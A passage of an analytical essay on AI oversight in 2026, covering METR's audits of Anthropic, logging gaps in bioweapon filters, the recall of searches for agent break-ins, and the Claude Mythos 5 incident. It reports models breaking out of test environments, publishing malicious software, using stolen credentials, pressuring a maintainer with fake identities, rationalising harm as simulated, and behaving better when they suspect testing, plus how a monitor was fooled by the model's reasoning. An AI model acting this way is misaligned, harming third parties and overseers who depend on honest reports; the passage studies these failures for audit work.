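| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa reported that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore compatible with both almost no change and nearly three times the old rate, so it can't show whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of two. METR also based its conclusion on evidence that it could not publish.

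Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was able to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing), intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

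Anthropic's reason is plausible, because if AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. But the same reason would justify withholding almost anything that would let an outsider check the result, and Anthropic, which benefits from secrecy, decides what to withhold on these grounds.

Readers can follow METR's benchmark analysis and see how the result changes with the assumptions, but the inputs are harder to verify. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at the released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, and that this argument fails only when the internal models are included. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun those models. The 80 per cent estimate and the finding that no bottleneck was holding back progress are harder still to check, because much of the evidence on both is missing.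 Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She had not seen the unredacted report, so she based this on the same public evidence available to any other reader.

METR's access revealed one difference that no outsider could have found. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a doubling. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it did not disclose how close that guess was to the threshold.

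In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quoted METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

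Anthropic also kept some control over the scope. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, which is an obvious thing to audit. METR had not reached any conclusion on that point, so the decision is not evidence of a bad result.

### METR staff inside the company

While that work was under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced broader terms, promising a METR team "employee-like access". According to 春夏冬, six METR employees received company hardware, desks and access to internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

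The exclusions are customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture and a few other predefined categories. Anthropic says it excludes architecture details because evaluators also work with its competitors and such details are seldom relevant to risk. Anthropic can approve exceptions. The six METR staff work under an enforceable contract and separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

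Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR's team is in the top one. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish, but Anthropic can require the others to delete text in set categories, such as text that reproduces confidential intellectual property. Anthropic has the final say on what falls into these categories. The evaluator may publish its opinion of any deletion, and METR may also state how much access it received.

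These terms are much better than some that METR had accepted weeks earlier. In its September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that it had written the first draft and that Anthropic could then review and edit the text. METR signed off on the final version, which appeared in Anthropic's documentation for the model.

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication | What the public did not get |
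|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 pilot | Full risk report, internal critique, written answers, one structured staff interview | Check before publication; no changes made | Training details, some comparisons between models |
| March 2026 review | Full risk report and other materials | Not stated in METR's summary | Five passages of the risk report |
| May 2026 review | Non-public materials, some from the earlier review | Not stated in METR's summary | Those materials |
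| May 2026 four-company report | Best internal models with raw reasoning; monitoring information | No approval right; could redact its own information or leave silently | Some supporting detail |
| September 2026 model test | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Could review and edit the summary | Not stated |
| October 2026 review | Full internal risk report only | Veto and unlimited redaction, both unused | Parts of Anthropic's own report |
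| November 2026 assessment | Wide internal data, about fifteen interviews, no use of unreleased models | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk team sees | No veto; redaction in set categories | Depends on how Anthropic applies the categories |

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, so the assessment did not test the new terms. But narrower redaction rights would not necessarily have produced a fuller report, because estimates of algorithmic progress might well count as confidential intellectual property under the new categories.

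The argument for embedding evaluators is that they depend less on records the company has selected. METR's history supports this. In 2025, its questions led to a corrected answer about chain-of-thought training, and in 2026, reading private reports changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring and research speed. While preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic also found an incident that its own search had missed. Embedded evaluators can also check whether a company fixes the problems they report. During a three-week exercise, METR and the research group Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but Bot Mutiny noted that METR has not verified this.

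The argument against embedding auditors is that working closely with a company makes them dependent on it. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An embedded team has more access to lose than one that reads a document from outside.

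METR's published criticism did not soften as its access grew. In 2025 it found the redactions justified and the evidence reasonably complete. A year later it wanted deleted material published and told readers that a public report had understated the pace of research. This is weak evidence against capture, because the models had also changed and nobody checked METR's work by repeating it, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings. METR agreed in every review of Anthropic's risk reports that catastrophic risk was low, and it may have been correct each time.

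On balance, the first argument is stronger about what METR learns, and the second is stronger about what METR publishes. The best evidence for the second argument is METR's own account of the claims it left out in May.

A second team with the same access, working separately, would help with both. Anthropic says it eventually wants several top-tier evaluators, though its other partners are at an early stage and have narrower rights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, an AI company in talks with Anthropic about evaluation. She said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Mowshowitz backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for evidence too sensitive to publish. Legislators could then read the full November report without giving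 it to competitors, and Anthropic would no longer decide alone who sees it.

Funding for these reviews is also unsettled. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. It says funding should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but no such source exists yet. For now, Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for similar work and is discussing trials that METR and other non-profits would fund themselves. Self-funding keeps evaluators from depending on Anthropic's fees, but it limits their work to what donors will support.

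### The OpenAI dismissals and the missing incident review

An evaluator inside a company also needs employees who feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

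The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts could both be true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share or through which channel, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively. The public evidence does not show which happened here. Either way, other employees may now be more careful around outside evaluators, even about things they are allowed to discuss. Clear written permission would reduce that risk. Anthropic's guidance to its staff is a start, but it would protect them better if it also ruled out punishment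 for good-faith mistakes.

METR has not yet published its review of Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it was planning to work with METR on an independent review. Nine days later, it published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). On 5 December, METR's home page featured an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but nothing comparable on Anthropic. The delay may only be due to the large number of transcripts to read. Until METR publishes its review, readers have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of what its models did.

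## Missing records and incomplete searches: two gaps Anthropic found in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic corrected its account of those incidents to add a fourth break-in that its July search had missed. In August, it had disclosed an unrelated gap. For eleven months, its filters against biological weapons had not covered the contractors who help train its models, and its alert records did not show this. There is no evidence that anyone altered a record in either case, so an auditor who checked the records only for tampering would have passed them both times.

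### Eleven months without alerts

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But until April 2026, the filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers for use in training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without the filters and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that many of those vendors could not have screened out a would-be attacker.

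The cause was one software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging. In Anthropic's words, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

One plausible reason for such a setting is that a developer's own researchers need to send models dangerous requests to test them, and blocking those requests would spoil the tests. That justifies turning off the blocking, but not the logging. Because the setting controlled both, a mistake about which traffic counted as internal turned off the blocking along with the logs that would have shown it was off.

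Suppose an auditor had asked for the alert log in early 2026 to check whether the classifiers covered all use of Anthropic's models. The log would have contained alerts from customer traffic, all of which could have been genuine and unaltered. It would have contained none from the contractor platforms, but an auditor would expect roughly that if the contractors were doing their jobs honestly. An alert log records only what a filter flags, so the auditor couldn't have told from the log whether the filter had found nothing on those platforms or had never run there.

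If every check had been logged, including those that found nothing, an auditor could have discovered the problem without reading any conversations, by comparing the number of exchanges on each platform with the number of checks. The contractor platforms had 133 million exchanges and no checks. An auditor could also have sent a forbidden test request through each platform and checked whether it triggered an alert.

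Both methods require a complete list of the ways people can reach the models, and Anthropic's list was incomplete. Anthropic later wrote that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A reviewer who relied only on that report, as Jurkovic and colleagues later did with the August report, would have had no reason to ask about the contractors.

### What the surviving conversations could show

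The raw conversations had survived separately from the alert records, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that a human had sent on the platforms during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
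| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | Not stated |
| Red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have served either harmful or legitimate purposes. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

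That conclusion is plausible, but the review was weakest for the transcripts most likely to include an attacker's. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's transcripts would most likely be among the 378, of which staff read 30. If 34 of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

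Reading the other 348 might not have settled the matter either. An attacker whose job is to ask for weapons advice writes much the same requests as an honest colleague. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to know who the contractors were and what they did with the answers, which the conversations don't show. Searching only the human side of the conversations could also miss a dangerous answer to a question that looked harmless.

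The Next Web did not report how Anthropic found the gap. This matters because routine checks that exposed it would probably expose similar ones, whereas a lucky discovery would be little evidence of what else is missing. That April, an outside tip exposed another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (a credential that lets software use a model). For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. But the tip concerned the key, and The Next Web treated the two failures as separate incidents.

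Anthropic wrote that the missing classifiers pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In August it also revised its February rating of the risk from its models from very low to low. The difference is one step on its scale, but for six months readers had relied on a rating that left out some 50,000 people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of its risk reports but had not done so as of August.

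### How the first search missed a break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests for break-ins. It began the review on 23 July, identified three break-ins by the next day, and disclosed them on 30 July.

Anthropic gathered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, but the AI agents it used to save time missed a batch that also had access. The search therefore failed at the collection stage, before anyone had to recognise a break-in.

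Anthropic found the missing batch in August while preparing files for METR's investigation. In effect, the preparation made the company list its transcripts a second time, and this accidental check revealed files that were not on the first list. The investigation had therefore produced a result before METR published anything.

The missing batch contained a fourth break-in. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* dated it to January 2026 and identified the model as an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had previously dated the earliest incident to April. The contractor Irregular had built the test environment in all four cases, so the problems with its work had gone unnoticed about three months longer than Anthropic first thought.

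On 2 September, a week before Anthropic disclosed the fourth case, a member of the US Congress complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered what period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones (Casar, 2026). An auditor should ask the same questions about any search that finds few problems.

Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic had written in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which implies that at least some logs existed. A network log would have been a better starting point than the AI agents' search, because it records which machines went online regardless of how anyone labelled the test.

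Routine monitoring had not filled the gap. Anthropic admitted on 31 August that its recent work on monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but had mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic relies on its monitoring to catch misbehaving models, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* Mowshowitz asks the company, "So, are you sure you would notice?" The question is fair, since Anthropic did not notice any of the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. But Mowshowitz overstated the case when he wrote that the AI had open internet access 141,006 times. That figure is the number of runs in which Anthropic thought access was possible.

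### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The search now included training environments, logs from subagents (helper agents that a model starts to do part of a task), everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (which tests its models for dangerous abilities), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

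A filter first searched the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9 per cent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

People could not have done the second stage themselves. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 380 working years to review 9.2 million transcripts. The runs with real break-ins each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, far too long to review in five minutes.

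The clean result's value as evidence depends on the search's recall, which is the share of true cases it finds. The July search found three of the four incidents now known, so its recall was at most 75 per cent, and lower if others remain undiscovered. A two-stage search finds a break-in only if the filter passes it on and Claude then recognises it, so overall recall is the filter's recall multiplied by the share of passed-on break-ins that Claude recognises. If the filter passes on 95 per cent of break-ins and Claude recognises 90 per cent of those, the search finds 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent.

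The figures below are illustrations, not measurements of Anthropic's search:

| Break-ins the filter passes on | Share of those that Claude recognises | Overall recall | Expected total if the search finds four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | About 4 |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | About 5 |
| 80% | 70% | 56% | About 7 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 10 |

Claude never sees the roughly 472 million transcripts that the filter discards, so a good second stage cannot make up for a poor filter. The filter could miss a break-in if, for example, the system had cut off the part of a tool's output that contained the address. But the filter sensibly did not depend on the models' own descriptions of their actions. SecurityWeek reported that the Opus 4.6 model never described its surroundings as a simulation, so a search for that idea, which was prominent in two of the earlier incidents, would have missed the fourth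 incident.

The second stage is harder to trust. When Anthropic ran a different Claude-based monitor on the transcript of one of the break-ins, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. That test doesn't measure the recall of the September search, which used its own instructions, but it shows that an AI reader can leave most of an incriminating transcript unflagged.

Human reviewers can also lower recall when they make the final decision on what the machine flags. In its August post on security, Anthropic disclosed that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer. The recall of a search that ends with human review therefore has a third multiplier, the share of correct flags that reviewers accept.

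The wider search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. Even if they were randomly selected from all the break-ins, a search that finds only 47 per cent of break-ins would find all four about one time in twenty. They were also probably easier to find than average, because Anthropic had already found them once and knew what they looked like when it designed the wider search.

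### Why a random-sample bound does not apply

It is simple to calculate how many cases could remain outside a search of 141,000 transcripts only if those transcripts are a random sample. If a share *p* of all transcripts contains a break-in, the chance that *n* random transcripts contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so a random sample with no break-ins rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate above about 3/*n*.

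For 141,000 transcripts, the limit is 3/141,000, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, 481 million transcripts could contain up to about 10,000 break-ins. This limit holds only if whoever reads the sample recognises every break-in in it.

Anthropic's July search doesn't support such a limit, both because it found three incidents instead of none and because it wasn't a random sample, in which every transcript has the same chance of selection. Anthropic deliberately chose runs where it thought internet access was possible, so break-ins should have been more common among them than elsewhere. But it also left out a batch that did have access, and no formula can predict how many break-ins a search misses through such an omission.

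The July runs were probably not a random sample. Six of the 141,006 involved break-ins, and the same rate across the 481 million transcripts in the wider search would mean about 20,000. That search found seven, the original six plus the run from January. It may have missed some, but it is far more likely that the July runs were unusually risky than that Anthropic overlooked nearly 20,000 break-ins.

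The September search was not a sample either, because its filter ran on all 481 million transcripts. If the search missed any break-ins in that set, either the filter or Claude failed to catch them. If its recall was high, its result is much stronger evidence than a clean random sample of 141,000 would have been, but it could be weaker evidence if the recall was very low. Only measuring the recall can show which is the case.

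An auditor could try to estimate how many break-ins the filter missed by reading a random sample of the transcripts it discarded. But if there were ten missed break-ins among 472 million transcripts, the auditor would have to read about 120 million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Planting known cases takes much less work. The auditor could add 300 realistic break-in transcripts to those being searched without telling the people who run the search. If the search finds all 300, its recall for cases like those is very probably at least 99 per cent. Anthropic could supply much of the material, because it has already rebuilt one of the incidents as a simulation in which its models often repeat the harmful behaviour. The test's weakness is that planted cases resemble known break-ins, so the auditor should vary them as widely as possible and not tell Anthropic how they were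 made.

### What counts as another case

Even a search with perfect recall finds only the kinds of cases it was designed to find. Anthropic reported finding no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which did not rule out milder ones. A month later, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed several kinds of milder cases. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins.

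The October disclosure is consistent with the September finding, but it would contradict a summary that shortened the finding to "no other incidents". The count of four also excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. The model took unauthorised actions online, but the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so there was no unintended connection for Anthropic to discover.

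This information is public because Anthropic searched its records and disclosed what it found. The disclosures therefore don't show whether Anthropic's records are better or worse than its competitors'. If Anthropic had stopped searching in July, its published total would still be three. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have found them and not disclosed them.

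Complete records would not have been enough either. Casar's letter cited OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, in which the company acknowledged that an internal team had seen its models' unauthorised communication as early as late May, but nobody had escalated it.

Anthropic has reason to be cautious about declaring a search finished. It had already corrected its 2025 account of training pressure on the chain of thought, and its August 2026 risk report, quoted by Mowshowitz, covered the same problem. The process that calculated the model's reward had access to the chain of thought in about 5.1 per cent of the episodes used to train Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent of those used to train Mythos 5. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all sources of this exposure before it found more.

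Anthropic's safety policy sets a goal of keeping logs of all critical AI development in one place and having AI search them for problems, which it calls "eyes on everything". Central logs would make such searches easier, and they might have prevented the July omission because the missing transcripts would have been stored with the others. They would have exposed the contractor gap only if no internal setting could keep traffic out of the logs. Anthropic planned to reach this goal by the time AI had doubled the pace of its research, but Mowshowitz concluded from the August report that it was still not close.

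## When a transcript misrepresents the system: the Claude Mythos 5 incident

Missing files delayed Anthropic's discovery of one break-in, but the transcript of the most serious one was complete and unaltered. Anthropic could read every action Claude Mythos 5 took and all the reasoning it wrote. The company still took about six weeks to reject its first explanation of the incident, because that explanation had come from the model.

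Mythos 5's task in the exercise was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. The model reached the real internet and published malicious software on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. For most of the run, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

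### Anthropic's two readings

In July, Anthropic largely accepted that account. It thought the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, because its prompt had ruled out internet access. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the program that runs a model during a test). But it added that Mythos 5 had gone further than it should have, whatever the model believed.

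The July post already contained a reason for doubt. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It took the date as a sign that the setup was staged, but the year was in fact 2026.

Anthropic had also warned earlier, in the Mythos 5 system card, a technical document about the model's abilities and safety, that the model sometimes acted recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

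By September, Anthropic blamed two faults in the model. One was biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had no new records of the Mythos 5 run, but it had spent longer studying the same transcript and had run experiments on the model that wrote it.

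The revised reading is still fairly mild. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, that it had a goal beyond the exercise, or that it tried to hide what it had done.

### Testing the model's account

In one experiment, Anthropic showed each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received during the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of these outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions, treated it as part of a simulation in 72 per cent, and did not address whether it was real in the other 27 per cent.

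Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs, but the gap between the fresh copies and the original probably exaggerates its bias. The fresh copies were asked a direct question, while the original was busy with a task. Only the original had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, which would have made a sensible person slower to conclude that the internet was real. The prompt does little to excuse the model's later mistake, when security companies' scanners installed the package and it took them for scripted actors.

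Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 per cent within 200 actions and was near zero by the time the model published the package. The model admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read (27 per cent, against 13 per cent otherwise). When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. The model then withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7 per cent.

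These answers are weak evidence of what the model was "thinking" during the run, because asking about harm suggests a possibility the model may not have been considering. Anthropic also found that the wording of a question affected the reply. The answers are better evidence that the model's statements were unreliable. Anthropic pointed out that some of them contradicted each other, so they could not all have been honest reports of its beliefs.

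The most informative experiments reran the model from chosen points in the transcript after researchers had changed the evidence in front of it.

| What Anthropic added before the rerun | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and acted outside the test environment in about 45% |
| Signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details | It wrote that the target might be real in 88%, and acted outside the test environment about as often as before |
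| A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet | It never continued with its original plan, but looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% |
| A reminder of which targets were allowed, just before its next action | It stopped at once in 90% |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |

If a mistaken belief had been driving the model, evidence against that belief should have changed its actions. The evidence changed what the model wrote but had little effect on what it did, which is the strongest argument against the July reading. Whether the targets were real did make some difference to Mythos 5's actions, though, since a plain statement stopped the original plan. The model seems to have continued on very little evidence and stopped only when it had something close to proof.

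The reruns are limited evidence because each began partway through a transcript that already contained the model's earlier choices, and a copy may simply have continued the pattern. The reminders support this explanation, since they became much less effective after a few turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum effect" also contributed to the biased reasoning.

Finally, Anthropic looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, translates this activity into a paragraph of text. In 44 (19 per cent) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool produced text describing a real environment, although the model had written nothing of the kind. A second tool measures how closely the activity resembles the pattern that usually precedes a given word. It detected words such as "perhaps" slightly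 more often where the model was calling its surroundings simulated (11.6 per cent of positions) than in comparison passages (8.2 per cent).

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. The first tool can produce made-up content, and Anthropic reported no comparison passages for the 19 per cent figure. Without the reruns, the internal evidence would not have justified changing the July reading.

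Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is odd for this incident, because both depend on the honesty of a model whose honesty is in question. The reruns are a better guide to why the model acted. In the same assessment, Anthropic says it has the most confidence in results that compare conditions, as the reruns do, because such results depend less on how strict the AI grader is.

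Reruns can also support a model's account. Claude Opus 4.7, which broke into a different company, wrote that its target was real but part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model acted against it (67 per cent of reruns with the evidence and 69 per cent without). A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and a stronger instruction from the operator cut it to zero. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if Opus 4.7's stated reasons were its real ones.

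### The monitor that accepted the explanation

An automatic monitor can make the same mistake as a human reader. The Claude-based monitor that flagged so little of the Mythos 5 run read the model's reasoning along with its actions, and it accepted the claim that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged far more. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, reliably caught the behaviour.

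But removing the reasoning from every transcript would be a bad remedy. The same monitor would have caught the break-in by Anthropic's internal research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. Its actions alone did not look alarming enough. It would be safer to run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have someone examine the cases where the results differ.

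### The UK institute's incident

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute had been running a hacking challenge with seven models, for a total of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside the permitted scope in one of its 35 runs.

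In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The internet access was deliberate this time, so a false promise of a sealed network cannot explain what Mythos 5 did. But the institute made its own mistake by misconfiguring the prompt in a number of runs, which led the model to think it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the model sometimes did the same thing when it had the instructions it needed.

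UK AISI was more cautious in August than Anthropic had been in July. It wrote that it could not yet be certain when the model understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis so far had produced mixed results.

Its fuller analysis came out in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used the summaries that periodically replace a model's earlier history during long tasks. They added facts to one summary suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

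With about four added facts, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every sampled run. When the prompt also included a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. As in Anthropic's reruns, an explicit instruction had much more effect than evidence did.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, all made by Anthropic.

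Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should produce mistakes in both directions, so this is good evidence of bias.

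The findings from UK AISI and Anthropic support each other, but they aren't two independent audits. The two teams shared transcripts and discussed their results as they worked. Both had a stake in the answer, since Anthropic had made the model and UK AISI had run the test. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for an outside review.

### Why newer models behaved better

In Anthropic's simulated version of these incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were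 aware of being evaluated.

The best evidence that training was a cause is a comparison Anthropic published in September. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished training it with more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic had removed a few early exercises of this kind from Mythos 5's training because it worried that they made the model lazy, and its staff found the version without them much more usable. It now calls the removal a mistake.

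Järviniemi and colleagues suggested a partial alternative explanation for why a later model, Opus 5.5, did much better in their tests. From reading its transcripts, they thought it more often recognised that someone might be testing its alignment, and that it generally held back when it did. If so, some of the improvement could disappear outside tests.

A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may attack more if it concludes that the targets aren't real and nobody will get hurt, as Mythos 5 apparently did. But it may attack less if it concludes that someone is watching its behavior, so a test score mixes the two effects.

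Both explanations could be right. Anthropic used simulations to measure the effect of its extra training, so the better-behaved copy of the model may also have been better at recognising a test. Comparing only runs in which a model never mentions a test would help, but would not settle the question if models can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Newer models do not always behave better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than its two predecessors. Järviniemi and colleagues later excluded that model from their edited-summary experiments because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

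The institute advises evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model writes that the test is a simulation. Anthropic is more cautious about such results because the model is right that it is in a simulation. The institute's advice seems sounder for an auditor, since some models also write that they are in a simulation during real use.

### How much written reasoning leaves out

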